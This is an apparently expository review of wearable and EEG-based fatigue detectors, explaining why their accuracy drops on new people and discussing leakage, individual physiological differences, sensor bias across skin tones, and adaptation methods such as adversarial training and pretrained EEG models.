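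Lu and colleagues reviewed 11 heartbeat-based detection systems and found accuracies from 44% to 100%. The 44% matches the largest study's accuracy on unseen drivers. Half of the 18 studies in the full review had fewer than ten participants. An earlier paper on 86 drivers, *Heart Rate Variability for Driver Sleepiness Classification in Real Road Driving Conditions*, had already questioned the high accuracies reported in some publications.

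Studies from 2026 confirm the loss with newer neural networks. Yip, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaGateNet*, built a network that processes rises and falls in the EEG separately. They tested it on recordings from two driving simulators:

- **SEED-VIG** contains recordings of 23 people who each drove for about two hours. The team labelled windows by eye closure: alert up to a PERCLOS of 35%, semi-fatigued from 35% to 70%, and fatigued above that.
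- **SADT** contains recordings of 11 people who took a lane-drift test. Their reaction times determined whether the preceding three seconds of EEG counted as alert or drowsy.

For the easier test, Yip and colleagues split each person's windows among the training, validation and test data. For the harder test, they split the data by person, so nobody in the test data had appeared in training.

In *SE-Driven Dynamic Convolution for Adaptive EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Detection*, Zhou, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested a much smaller network, also on SEED-VIG. They used 21 of the drivers and only two classes, split at a PERCLOS of 50%. Their second dataset, MESD, appears to be the balanced version of SADT under another name, as both have 11 drivers and 2,022 three-second windows, half of them drowsy.

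| Study and data | Classes | Accuracy on people also in training | Accuracy on new people | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamrud and colleagues: EEG, 12 drivers | 2 | 91% | 54% | 37 |
| *Heart Rate Variability for Classification of Alert Versus Sleep Deprived Drivers*: ECG, 86 drivers | 2 or 3 | 85% or 64% | 44% | 41 or 20 |
| Song and colleagues: eye tracking and ECG, 34 controllers | 2 | 85.2% | 71.0% | 14 |
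| Yip and colleagues: EEG, SEED-VIG, 23 drivers | 3 | 81.9% | 55.6% | 26 |
| Yip and colleagues: EEG, SADT (balanced), 11 drivers | 2 | 96.8% | 83.2% | 14 |
| Yip and colleagues: EEG, SADT (unbalanced), 11 drivers | 2 | 96.8% | 84.5% | 12 |
| Zhou and colleagues: EEG, SEED-VIG, 21 drivers | 2 | 97.5% | 85.4% | 12 |
| Zhou and colleagues: EEG, MESD, 11 drivers | 2 | 96.5% | 79% | 18 |

Even the smaller losses in accuracy mean many more errors. When accuracy falls from 97.5% to 85.4%, the detector goes from misclassifying about one window in 40 to about one in seven.

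The loss on SADT may be larger than the table shows. Yip and colleagues also report an F1 score for each class, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. For new people in the balanced data, these scores are 65% for alert and 71% for drowsy, which average 68%, but elsewhere the paper gives the average as 83%. The two averages are hard to reconcile. If the lower one is right, accuracy on new people was probably well below 83.2%.

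A high score on familiar people can also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Yip and colleagues compared their network with ten others on SEED-VIG. Of those ten, the best on familiar people scored 79.8% but fell to 42.2% on new people, where it ranked ninth. The worst on familiar people scored 62.8% but came second on new people, with 47.9%. The differences on new people were small compared with the variation between test groups, so the ranking on new people is uncertain. However, in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues on SEED-VIG, all six networks ranked in the same order on familiar and new people.

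### Why the loss varies

The loss of accuracy may depend on the number of classes. On SEED-VIG, accuracy fell by 26 points in Yip and colleagues' study, which used three classes, and by 12 points in Zhou and colleagues' study, which used two. The studies also used different networks, window lengths and selections of data, which could also explain the difference. To compare the results fairly, we need the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of a model that always outputs the most common class.

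In the three-class data, 43.7% of windows were semi-fatigued, so always answering "semi-fatigued" would be 43.7% accurate. The distance from there to 100% is 56.3 points. On familiar people, the network by Yip and colleagues covered 68% of that distance:

(81.9 − 43.7) / (100 − 43.7) = 0.68

On new people, the three-class network closed only 21% of the gap between its baseline and perfect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues balanced their two-class data, so the baseline there is 50%. Their two-class network closed 95% of the gap on familiar people and 71% on new ones. The three-class network therefore lost more accuracy on new people, even after allowing for its lower baseline.

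Three classes are harder to tell apart than two, partly because the middle one borders both of the others. The network by Yip and colleagues detected about 82% of the fatigued windows from familiar people but only 28% from new people, classifying 49% as semi-fatigued and 23% as alert. Its overall accuracy of 55.6% was much higher than its detection rate for fatigue, the class that matters most.

The lane-drift data exclude many of the hardest cases. According to Zhou and colleagues, a window counts as fatigued if reaction times were more than 2.5 times the alert level, and as alert if they were less than 1.5 times that level. The dataset leaves out everything in between. It also leaves out 16 of the original 27 drivers because their sessions did not provide at least 50 labelled windows of each kind. Every new driver in this test was therefore clearly alert at some times and clearly drowsy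 at others. Scores on new people would probably be lower if the test included everyone.

Some labels may also be easier to predict in a new person than others. In SEED-VIG, the label depends on eye closure, and eye movements produce electrical signals that reach the EEG electrodes on the forehead. A model could use those signals, which may be similar across drivers, without detecting fatigue in the brain. When Zhou and colleagues removed the two electrodes closest to the eyes, accuracy on new people fell from 85.4% to 83.0%, which suggests that eye signals were not the main source of the network's accuracy. Removing all seven frontal electrodes reduced it to 78.4%, but that drop may partly reflect lost brain signals, because frontal electrodes also record brain activity that changes with fatigue.

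A person can seem especially hard to classify when the score used to label their fatigue is often near the cutoff. The lowest accuracy in that study, 73.3%, was for a driver whose PERCLOS was often close to the 50% cutoff. A small change in eye closure would have reversed many of this driver's labels, so even a detector with a perfect measure of brain activity would have made errors.

Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons why their network lost more accuracy on the lane-drift data than on SEED-VIG. For the lane-drift data, it trained on only 10 people in each round, compared with 20 for SEED-VIG, and the labels came from reaction times, which are noisier than eye closure. Both reasons are plausible, but the datasets differed in both ways at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

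The loss also depends on how much leakage inflated the first score. In the data that Kamrud and colleagues re-analysed, each state came from a single five-minute block, which made shuffled windows unusually easy to classify. A large loss can therefore result from an inflated first score as well as from poor performance on new people. For someone choosing a detector, the score on new people matters more than the size of the loss.

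### The controller study in detail

Song and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.0% on new controllers. Of their 7,766 windows, 5,157 were alert, so a device that always output "alert" would be right on 66.4% of them. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the 71.0% is an average over people, who contributed different numbers of windows. Accuracy also varied so much between people that a 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 64% to 78%, which includes 66.4%.

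The AUC shows the problem more clearly, because a model cannot raise it by favouring the common class. It fell from 0.93 with shuffled windows to 0.60 on new people, where 0.5 is guessing. The team also tested two conventional models:

| Model | AUC, shuffled windows | AUC, new people | Accuracy, new people | Recall, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.51 | 62.5% | 20% |
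| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.44 | 69.5% | 12% |
| Neural network | 0.93 | 0.60 | 71.0% | 23% |

The random forest was almost as accurate as the neural network on new people, although it was slightly worse than chance at ranking fatigued windows above alert ones. Most windows were alert, so it could be right most of the time by rarely labeling one "fatigued".

The neural network's recall of 23% would mean that it missed more than three-quarters of the fatigued windows, even though the team had weighted errors on fatigued windows 2.5 times as heavily as errors on alert ones to discourage misses. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more fatigue, but with an AUC of only 0.60 it would also cause many false alarms. Averaging several successive outputs made them steadier but did not overcome the differences between people.

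The 23% figure may be too low. The paper also reports an average recall of 67% for the held-out people who had any fatigued windows. The others had nothing to detect, so their recall is undefined. If the software recorded it as zero, that would have pulled down the average. For example, if 12 of the 34 people had fatigued windows and the other 22 counted as zero, an average recall of 67% among the 12 would become about 24% overall.

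This explanation cannot be complete, because the paper also gives a median recall of 0.66%. A median above zero means the detector found some fatigue in at least half of the people. If recall among people with fatigued windows averaged 67%, the overall average could not be lower than about 33%. The figures therefore probably come from different training runs. The paper also gives two average accuracies for the same test, 71.0% and 75.2%, which again suggests different runs. The AUC is also uncertain, because it too is undefined for a person whose windows all belong to one class.

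Accuracy varied between people from 0% to 100%, and recall among people with fatigued windows ranged from 0% to 99.5%. An accuracy of 0% is possible if all of a person's windows have one label and the model always gives the other. In the SEED-VIG experiment by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy for individual drivers ranged only from about 73% to 92%. A controller about to use the device can infer little from the 71% average about how well it will work for them. Differences in physiology, habits and sensitivity to fatigue could contribute to the variation between people, as could the labels.

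Accuracy on familiar people also varied. Song and colleagues report 83% to 89% for essentially the same network in different analyses with shuffled windows, so the loss on new people is 12 to 18 points, depending on which figure we use. They consider the shuffled result optimistic and conclude that the system is not ready to serve as a stand-alone alarm for new controllers.

### When testing on familiar people is fair

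Some detectors will never be used on a new person. An airline or control centre could record every employee in advance and train the model on all of them. Kamrud and colleagues accept that such a model does not need testing on unseen people, provided that its developers state clearly whom it is for. Their example is a brain–machine interface built for a known group of users. A LOSO test would underestimate the accuracy of such a model because it would withhold training data that the real system would have.

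Even when the users are known in advance, the test data should come later than the training data, because a working detector learns from a person's past recordings and then classifies new ones. A developer could train on Monday's shift and test on Thursday's, for example. Electrode contact, sleep and time of day may all have changed by then, as they would in normal use. Shuffling the windows breaks this order, so the model learns from the seconds before and after each test window.

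Song and colleagues adapted their network to each new controller by retraining it with 30% of that person's windows. This raised the reported recall from 23% to 40%, but they chose the windows at random, so many overlapped with the test windows. They recommend retraining on an earlier continuous stretch of recording, or on a separate scenario.

Testing on later recordings from the same people would also show how much of the loss comes from leakage and how much from testing on new people. If a detector scored 97% with shuffled windows, 88% on the same people a week later and 85% on strangers, leakage and time would account for most of the drop. If the week-later score were 95% instead, differences between people would be the main problem. SEED-VIG doesn't allow this comparison across days because it contains only one two-hour drive from each of its 23 drivers.

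## Why does the same fatigue look different in different people?

A detector trained on one group of people can fail on a new person whose signals fall in a range the model rarely saw in training. It can also fail because the same signal may indicate alertness in one person and fatigue in another. Kamrud and colleagues attributed the drop in performance in their driving data to the difference in range. But people also differ in how their bodies respond to lost sleep, and some of those differences last for years.

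### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let x be the model's input, such as heart rate, and y the label. P(y|x) is then the probability of a label given the input, for example the chance that a driver with a heart rate of 71 is sleepy. In covariate shift, the inputs of persons A and B have different distributions, but the link between input and label is the same:

P_A(x) ≠ P_B(x), while P_A(y|x) = P_B(y|x)

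In concept shift, the link itself differs:

P_A(y|x) ≠ P_B(y|x)

Here are three invented drivers, with heart rates in beats per minute:

| Driver | Alert | Sleepy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 55 | 51 | −4 |
| Ben | 75 | 71 | −4 |
| Carla | 65 | 69 | +4 |

No single heart-rate threshold works for both drivers. An alarm that sounds below 53 would work for Anna but never sound for Ben, while one that sounds below 73 would work for Ben but sound constantly for Anna. The difference between the drivers is covariate shift, because their heart rates don't overlap, so no value means "alert" for one and "sleepy" for the other. A more flexible rule, such as "sleepy near 51 or near 71", could fit both drivers, but a model trained only on Anna's data could not learn the part about Ben.

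If we subtract each driver's alert heart rate, Anna and Ben are both at 0 when alert and −4 beats per minute when sleepy, so an alarm at −2 works for both. That alarm would never sound for Carla, whose heart rate rises when she is sleepy, perhaps because she is fighting to stay awake. Adding a second alarm at +2 would not help if Anna's and Ben's heart rates also rise by 4 beats per minute in heavy traffic, when they are fully alert. A change of +4 would then mean "alert" for them and "sleepy" for Carla. Because of this difference, called concept shift, no rule based only on the change in heart rate can be right for all three.

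The type of shift also depends on the model's inputs. If a fourth driver had an alert heart rate of 71, that value would mean "alert" for him and "sleepy" for Ben. This is concept shift in raw heart rates, but it disappears once the model also receives each driver's baseline. A short recording of each driver while alert provides that baseline. A developer would also need recordings of Carla when she is sleepy to discover that her heart rate rises then.

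In principle, a developer can correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by p_test(x) / p_train(x), so that examples resembling the new person count for more. Kamrud and colleagues explain that this works only if the training data cover the new person's whole range. If nobody in training had a heart rate above 80, there would be no examples to weight for a person whose heart rate goes higher. Five frequency bands from 64 EEG electrodes make 320 features, so gaps in coverage are very likely. Weighting also doesn't correct concept shift. For Carla, it would favour the examples that look most like hers but have the opposite label.

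### Hearts and brains at rest

Resting heart rate varies much more between people than within one person. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) analysed nearly 33 million daily readings from 92,457 people who wore Fitbit wristbands or watches. Individual averages ranged from 40 to 109 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 7.7, while the standard deviation of one person's daily readings was only about 3. By comparison, the heart rates of the eleven sleep-deprived drivers described earlier fell by about 8 beats per minute on average, and one driver's fell by less than 2.

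A device cannot determine someone's baseline from a user profile. Age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and average sleep together explained no more than 10% of the variation in resting heart rate between people. Information about fitness helps a little. In *What Is behind Changes in Resting Heart Rate and Heart Rate Variability?*, Altini and Plews (2021) analysed morning readings from 28,175 users of a phone app and found that age, sex, BMI and training habits explained 19% of the variation in heart rate and 15% of the variation in RMSSD, a measure of beat-to-beat variability.

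Age affects RMSSD more than it affects heart rate. In *Sex and age differences in the association between heart rate variability*, RMSSD averaged about 51 milliseconds (ms) in younger adults and 32–34 ms in older ones. The standard deviation was around 25 ms in every group, so RMSSD also varied widely among people of similar age. A decision tree that tests whether RMSSD is below 25 ms would partly sort people by age.

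EEG rhythms also differ between people. *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models*, a 2025 review, reports that alpha activity peaks at anywhere from 7 to 14 cycles per second in healthy adults. If someone's alpha rhythm peaks at 7.5, just below the usual alpha band, a detector will count much of it as theta, which many models use as a sign of fatigue. Skull thickness and the folding of the brain's surface also affect how strongly a signal reaches each electrode, so the same brain activity can produce different voltages in two people.

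These patterns are largely inherited and stable. *Assisted closed-loop optimization of SSVEP-BCI efficiency* cites a study of 688 Dutch adults that attributed 71–83% of the variation in alpha frequency to genes. However, *Genetic foundations of interindividual neurophysiological variability* reports that even identical twins can be told apart by their brain activity. This helps explain why a model can easily learn to recognise a person instead of their fatigue.

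### Different responses to the same lost sleep

Researchers have to deprive the same people of sleep more than once to find out whether the body's response to lost sleep is also a stable trait. *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* (Chua, Yeo and colleagues, 2014) analysed recordings of 12 young men who had stayed awake for at least 26 hours on two occasions, 2.5 to 15 months apart. The men took a ten-minute reaction test every two hours while the team recorded their heartbeat, EEG and eyes.

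The team measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between people:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An ICC of 1 would mean each man had the same result on both occasions, apart from any shift common to the whole group, while an ICC of 0 would mean the men had no lasting differences. The team also calculated how much of the variation during sleep deprivation they could predict from each man's rested values, and how stable the remaining differences were.

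| Signal during sleep deprivation | Variance explained by rested value | ICC of what remained |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 86.6% | 0.72 |
| SDNN (overall heart rate variability) | 81.3% | 0.66 |
| EEG theta power | 66.3% | 0.53 (not significant) |
| EEG alpha power | 62.3% | 0.76 |
| PERCLOS (eye closure) | under 0.01% | 0.91 |

For heart rate, most of the differences between sleep-deprived men were already present when they were rested. Correcting for each man's baseline would remove those differences and leave 13.4% of the variance. About 72% of that remainder, or roughly a tenth of the original total, came from stable personal differences. That share is small, but so is the effect of sleepiness on heart rate. By contrast, rested men rarely closed their eyes for long, so their eye closure when rested did not predict who would do so after a night without sleep.

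These figures probably overstate how stable people are in ordinary life, because the men lay propped up in dim light, ate identical hourly snacks and had avoided caffeine and alcohol for a week. The ICCs also don't show whether anyone responded like Carla, because a consistently small fall in heart rate would produce a high ICC, and so would a consistent rise.

In *Deriving heart rate variability indices from cardiac monitoring*, Buendia, Forcolin and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 3,500 five-minute windows from 76 drivers on real roads. On average, heart rate fell and variability rose as drivers rated themselves sleepier. The team also found an unexpected rise in measures they linked to sympathetic activity, and they suggest that sleepy drivers were stressed by trying to avoid an accident. In *Beyond the time-on-task*, by contrast, heart rate was higher in the periods that an EEG index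 labelled as fatigued. Both results are group averages, so neither shows how many individuals respond in the opposite direction.

People also differ in how badly they perform after losing sleep. Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017), in *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, twice kept 23 healthy adults awake for 36 hours, with 27 days to almost six years between sessions. The best performer averaged 0.35 lapses and errors per ten-minute test and the worst averaged 23.25. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistent the differences between people were across sessions, was 0.82 for the average of a person's two sessions. This is equivalent to about 0.69 for a single session, which still indicates a fairly stable trait. Among another 24 adults, who slept only four hours a night for five nights, the range was 0.55 to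 24.84.

People who felt sleepier did not reliably perform worse. Average Karolinska sleepiness ratings in the 36-hour experiment ranged from 2.7 to 8.8, but their correlation with lapses was only 0.29, which was not statistically significant in a group this small. The choice of label therefore affects which people a detector learns to classify as fatigued. If the label is based on hours awake, a resilient person may be labeled "fatigued" while still reacting quickly. Their body signals might resemble those of a rested person, and the detector's "alert" output would then count as an error even though the person was still performing well.

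### Changes within one person

Even a good personal baseline can become outdated. Altini and Plews compared users' morning readings with their own averages. On days when users reported being sick, heart rate was 6% higher and RMSSD 10% lower. After heavy drinking, heart rate was again 6% higher and RMSSD 12% lower. The average resting heart rate in the study was 57, so a 6% rise is about 3.4 beats, which would offset most of the 4-beat fall that signals sleepiness in Anna or Ben. Altini and Plews conclude that HRV is sensitive to stress but not specific to any one cause.

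Other changes were smaller. Heart rate differed by 1.6% between the two halves of the menstrual cycle, and RMSSD by 3.2%. The Fitbit wearers' average resting heart rate was about 2 beats per minute higher in early January than in late July. But about 20% of wearers had at least one week in which their resting heart rate varied by 10 beats per minute or more.

In Chua's experiment, heart rate fell and its variability rose during the men's usual sleeping hours, while alpha power declined. Time of day and hours awake changed together, as they did in the 30-hour vigil by Duverger's team, so their effects are hard to separate. Buendia's motorway study has the same problem because it compared evening and night drives with a baseline from each person's morning drive. The timing of the body clock also varies between people, so two drivers at 3 a.m. may be at different points in their daily cycle.

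*Mapping EEG Metrics* lists caffeine, stress and hormones among the factors that alter EEG. Caffeine can make a tired person more alert, so some of the change in the signal may reflect a real improvement. Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, also affects people differently. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* found that its effect on a person's reaction time was highly repeatable (ICC 0.90), but its effect on how sleepy they felt was not (0.19). In Buendia's study, HRV was unusually unstable early in the drives, probably because the drivers were nervous about starting the test, so the team discarded the first ten minutes of every drive.

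**Posture and exertion.** *A Comparative Study Between ECG- and PPG-Based Heart Rate Sensors* found only moderate agreement between people's RMSSD when lying down and when sitting (ICC about 0.6). Exertion also affects heart rate. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025), average heart rate was 69 beats per minute at rest and 98 during very light cycling. That 29-beat rise is more than three times the average fall in the sleep-deprived drivers. If someone walks or lifts at work, a detector needs data on their activity to interpret their heart rate.

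### Differences caused by the device

Some of the variation comes from the sensor. An EEG electrode in a slightly different position picks up a different mix of brain activity, and poor contact adds noise. Careful fitting can limit both problems. Chua's team found no significant effect of electrode contact quality on the differences in the men's sleep EEG, but a user putting on a headband alone may not fit it as well. For optical sensors, *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, a 2026 review, lists movement, poor fit, tattoos, hair and skin tone as causes of error.

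Skin tone matters because melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs the green light that most wrist sensors use. Results differ on how much this affects heart rate readings. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* found that errors generally did not vary with skin tone. Mulholland and colleagues measured skin colour with an instrument instead of by eye. In their 28 participants, darker skin did not significantly increase the error of an Apple or Garmin device, but it added about 1 beat per minute to the error of an armband sold for monitoring workers.

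Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences during hard exercise in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, which compared a Fitbit with a chest strap in 25 young adults. At rest, the average error was 2–3 beats per minute in every group. During hard cycling, it was 3.5 beats for people with light skin, 14.9 for medium skin and 16.5 for dark skin. Skin tone may not explain the whole difference, because all eight participants with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin, and the dark-skinned group had a higher average BMI.

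Average error can also hide unequal data quality. People with dark skin made up 36% of Mulholland's participants but accounted for 56–62% of the extreme errors on each device and 85% of the armband's missing readings. The team found no cause for the missing readings. The researchers removed the extreme errors before comparing accuracy, so the 1-beat difference excludes the armband's worst failures. These failures especially matter for fatigue detectors because a single missed beat can greatly inflate RMSSD.

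Body size may weaken the optical signal more than skin tone does. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, cite simulations in which signal strength fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin, but by more than 60% between normal weight and severe obesity. The effects were smaller when they tested four watches on 58 people. The watches' average heart rate errors were only 2.5–3.9 beats per minute. Readings from people with higher BMI were more systematically biased and less reliable, but their average error was not significantly larger. Readings were off by 4.5% in people with the darkest skin in the sample and by 2.7–2.9% in the others, but that darkest group had only four people.

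These skin-tone experiments measured heart rate, not HRV, which depends on timing each beat precisely. *A Comparative Study* tested HRV by comparing an optical sensor with a chest strap in different age groups. When participants were sitting, the two devices' RMSSD readings differed by about 3 ms on average in people aged 40 or younger and by 12 ms in older people, which is more than a third of the typical RMSSD in older adults. A watch could therefore measure heart rate well but still give a fatigue detector poor HRV data.

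The evidence suggests that optical heart rate readings at rest are similarly accurate across skin tones, but that people with darker skin may get more missing data and larger errors during exertion. None of these experiments tested a fatigue detector, so they don't show whether wearable detectors miss more fatigue in some groups.

*Who does drowsiness detection protect?*, published in November 2026 by ALFIE, a European project on AI fairness, describes an audit of six models that detect drowsiness from images of drivers. The F1 score differed by 27 to 42 points between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not reveal. Cameras and wearables fail for different reasons, so these gaps may not apply to wearables, but researchers could compare missed cases across groups in the same way.

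### Who is missing from the studies

Participants in sensor tests often differ from the people who will use the devices. *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies* (Schipper, Oumar Djibrillah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 186 tests of consumer optical sensors. The median study had no participants who were over 65, had obesity or had dark skin. Across the studies that gave enough information, 20% of participants were over 65 and 14% had obesity, so a small number of studies supplied most of the data on these groups. Only 19% of studies reported skin tone.

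Sleep-loss experiments also tend to study a narrow range of people. Chua's participants were all healthy ethnic-Chinese men aged 22 to 30. Dennis and colleagues accepted adults up to 50, but only if they slept regular hours, had no sleep disorder and took no medication other than oral contraceptives. Both teams excluded extreme morning and evening types. These rules make it easier to isolate the effect of lost sleep, but they exclude shift workers, people with sleep apnoea and people who take beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Some of these people are especially likely to be tired at work.

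Small samples can also miss an unusual response by chance. Suppose one person in ten responds like Carla. A study with 14 participants, the average in the 2021 review of wearable fatigue detectors, would have a 23% chance of including nobody like her (0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23) and a 36% chance of including exactly one. If it included exactly one, a leave-one-subject-out test would evaluate that person with a model trained only on people who respond differently. The detector might fail completely for them, but they would contribute only one of the 14 scores in the average.

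## Does adapting the detector to the person close the gap?

Adaptation can raise a detector's accuracy on a new person, but the largest reported gains come from tests that used information a working device would not have, such as the person's later recordings or correct labels. Some methods need no data from the new user, others need unlabeled recordings, and the most demanding need recordings labeled for fatigue. More data from the user lets a developer correct for more of the differences between people, but makes the device harder to introduce.

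### More varied training data

The simplest remedy is to train on more people, and on more varied people. This reduces covariate shift, because a new user's signals are more likely to fall in a range the model has already seen. It also adds more examples of unusual responses to the training data. If one person in ten responds like Carla, the invented driver whose heart rate rises when she is sleepy, a study of 200 people would include about 20 like her.

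Extra people help with a case like Carla's only if the inputs contain something besides the change in heart rate that sets her apart.

### Removing identity from the features

Domain-adversarial training discourages a model from using patterns that identify individuals. *Cross-subject Muscle Fatigue Detection via Adversarial and Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Zhu and Meng, 2026) used it to detect fatigue in calf muscles. Twelve healthy volunteers with an average age of about 20 did single-leg calf raises until exhausted, rating their fatigue from 0 to 10 after every five raises. The researchers grouped ratings of 0–2, 4–6 and 8–10 into three classes and discarded the ratings in between.

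The network's feature extractor turns each muscle recording into 128 numbers. A fatigue classifier uses those numbers to predict one of the three fatigue levels, and a domain classifier uses them to predict which of the nine training participants produced the recording. If the domain classifier succeeds, the numbers still contain information about identity.

Networks learn by calculating gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and then changing the weights to reduce it. Lin and colleagues placed a gradient-reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradients coming back by −λ. The domain classifier therefore gets better at identifying people, while the feature extractor changes in whatever way makes this harder. The total loss, or error to minimise, is:

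L_total = L_fatigue + α L_contrastive + β L_domain

The researchers set α to 0.5 and β to 0.8. For the feature extractor's weights θ, the reversal layer changes the sign of the last term, so the gradient becomes:

∂L_fatigue/∂θ + α ∂L_contrastive/∂θ − λβ ∂L_domain/∂θ

The strength of the reversal grows during training. If p is the fraction of training completed, then:

λ = 0.2 × [2 / (1 + e^(−5p)) − 1]

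This gives 0 at the start, about 0.17 halfway through and almost 0.20 at the end, so the network can learn something about fatigue before the pressure to remove identity builds up.

Removing identity can also remove information about fatigue, because the two can be correlated in the training data. If one participant is fatigued in 80% of windows and another in 20%, knowing who produced a window makes its label much easier to predict. Lin's participants all went from rested to exhausted, which limits this problem. It would be worse in a workforce with separate day and night crews.

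The middle term in the loss comes from supervised contrastive learning, which pulls windows with the same label together and pushes windows with different labels apart, whoever they came from. For window i, with features z_i scaled to length 1, the loss is:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} ln [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ]

Here P(i) is the set of other windows in the batch with the same label as window i, and A(i) is the set of all other windows in the batch. The product z_i·z_p measures similarity and equals 1 when two windows have identical features. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences.

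Suppose the batch contains one other window with the same label, at a similarity of 0.9, and one with a different label, at 0.7. Dividing by τ gives 18 and 14, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−4)), or about 0.02. If both similarities were 0.9, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and training would push the windows with different labels apart. Fatigued windows from two different people count as a matching pair, so training pushes the network to use features they share.

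Lin and colleagues trained on nine people and tested on the other three, in four rounds. Accuracy averaged 93.5%. In one round, they also tested what each part of the loss contributed:

| Training loss | Accuracy on three new people |
|---|---|
| Fatigue only | 62.4% |
| Fatigue and domain | 81.9% |
| Fatigue and contrastive | 87.5% |
| All three | 95.3% |

A 33-point gain would close most gaps, but it was measured on three people, in the round where the full network did best. The researchers also tracked accuracy on those three people during training and don't describe a separate group for choosing the settings, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

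Their scaling of the signals is a bigger concern. They divided each person's muscle signal by the 95th percentile of its strength over the whole session, which ended in exhaustion. A device can't calculate that number in the middle of a shift. Muscle signals often strengthen as a muscle tires, so the scaled value partly reveals how close the person is to exhaustion.

The method may also not work as well for sleepiness, because everyone did the same exercise and a tiring muscle may behave more similarly across people than a sleepy driver's heart does. For EEG, *Enhancing Fatigue Detection through Heterogeneous Multi-Source Data Integration and Cross-Domain Modality Imputation* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, GDANN, that combines adversarial training with artificially generated data, and credits it with high accuracy across people. Neither adversarial nor contrastive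 training can detect that a new user responds in the opposite direction to everyone in the training data.

### Large pretrained models

Another approach is to start with a model already trained on a large collection of recordings, often called a foundation model. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 such models for EEG. Most learn by reconstructing hidden parts of a recording. This requires no fatigue labels, so developers can use thousands of hours of EEG from many people and devices. A few models, such as BIOT, also learn from ECG.

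Researchers can apply a pretrained model to fatigue by freezing it and training a small classifier on its output (linear probing) or by adjusting all of its weights (full fine-tuning). In both cases, the labelled data can come from other people, so the new user doesn't have to provide any.

Frozen models have predicted vigilance poorly in new people. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested them on SEED-VIG, the simulated-driving dataset labelled by eye closure, and found R² values from −0.30 to 0.08. Always predicting the average eye closure would give an R² of 0, so some models did worse than that. The best model's typical error was only about 4% smaller than that of the constant prediction (√0.92 ≈ 0.96).

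The correlation between the models' outputs and eye closure was better, reaching 0.56. The two results are compatible if the outputs rise and fall with drowsiness but give the wrong level. With the level and scale corrected, a correlation of 0.56 would give an R² of about 0.31. A baseline recording from each driver might provide part of that correction.

*NeuroDuo-EEG* (2026), which introduces another pretrained model, reports that 90.2% of the variation in eye closure in its test recordings from this dataset occurred within a drive and only 9.8% between drives. To score well, a model therefore has to follow changes during a drive, not just learn which drivers are generally drowsy. But the usual test for pretrained models uses only four recordings, so one unusual driver could change the result considerably.

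*NeuroDuo-EEG* also notes that the dataset's 23 recordings come from 21 people. Other papers, including *LBSNet* (2026), report 23 drivers. If researchers treat each recording as a different person, the same driver could appear in both the training and test data.

These results are hard to compare with those of small networks on the same dataset, because the pretrained models predicted eye closure as a number, while the small networks sorted it into two classes. *LBSNet* describes a network that divides the classes at 35% eye closure, and Zhou and colleagues divided them at 50%. The 85.4% accuracy that Zhou's team reported on new drivers therefore can't be compared with an R² of 0.08.

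In direct comparisons across many EEG tasks, pretrained models do slightly better than models trained from scratch if researchers fine-tune them fully. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, nine of ten fine-tuned models had a better average rank than EEGNet, a small convolutional network trained from scratch. When the researchers kept the pretrained weights frozen, only five of the ten ranked above EEGConformer, another network trained from scratch.

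A model can rank higher while being only slightly more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared six pretrained models with EEGNet on people left out of training, using ten datasets, none of them about fatigue. The best pretrained model averaged 70.7% balanced accuracy and EEGNet 64.7%, though EEGNet has about 3,400 adjustable parameters and the best pretrained model has 5.9 million. Another of the six, BIOT, learned almost none of the tasks. With their weights frozen, the pretrained models averaged 43–63%, all below EEGNet, partly because their internal features were averaged before classification.

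The studies disagree about whether larger models perform better. *OmniEEG-Bench* found that larger models tended to rank higher, as did models pretrained on more datasets. The number of people and hours in the pretraining data mattered less, which suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 13 datasets, including SEED-VIG, and found that larger models did not reliably do better and that networks trained from scratch remained competitive.

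Pretrained models might still be worth using if they worked better with poor signals, which are common in wearables. Širca and colleagues added noise about three times as powerful as the EEG. The model BrainOmni lost 6 points of balanced accuracy, while the others lost 12 to 20. But when they set about half the electrodes to zero, BrainOmni lost almost 13 points, more than any other model. It lost only 2.4 points when they left out the missing electrodes instead of replacing them with zeros. For a headband with loose electrodes, how the software handles missing signals could matter as much as the choice of model.

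### Standardising each person's features

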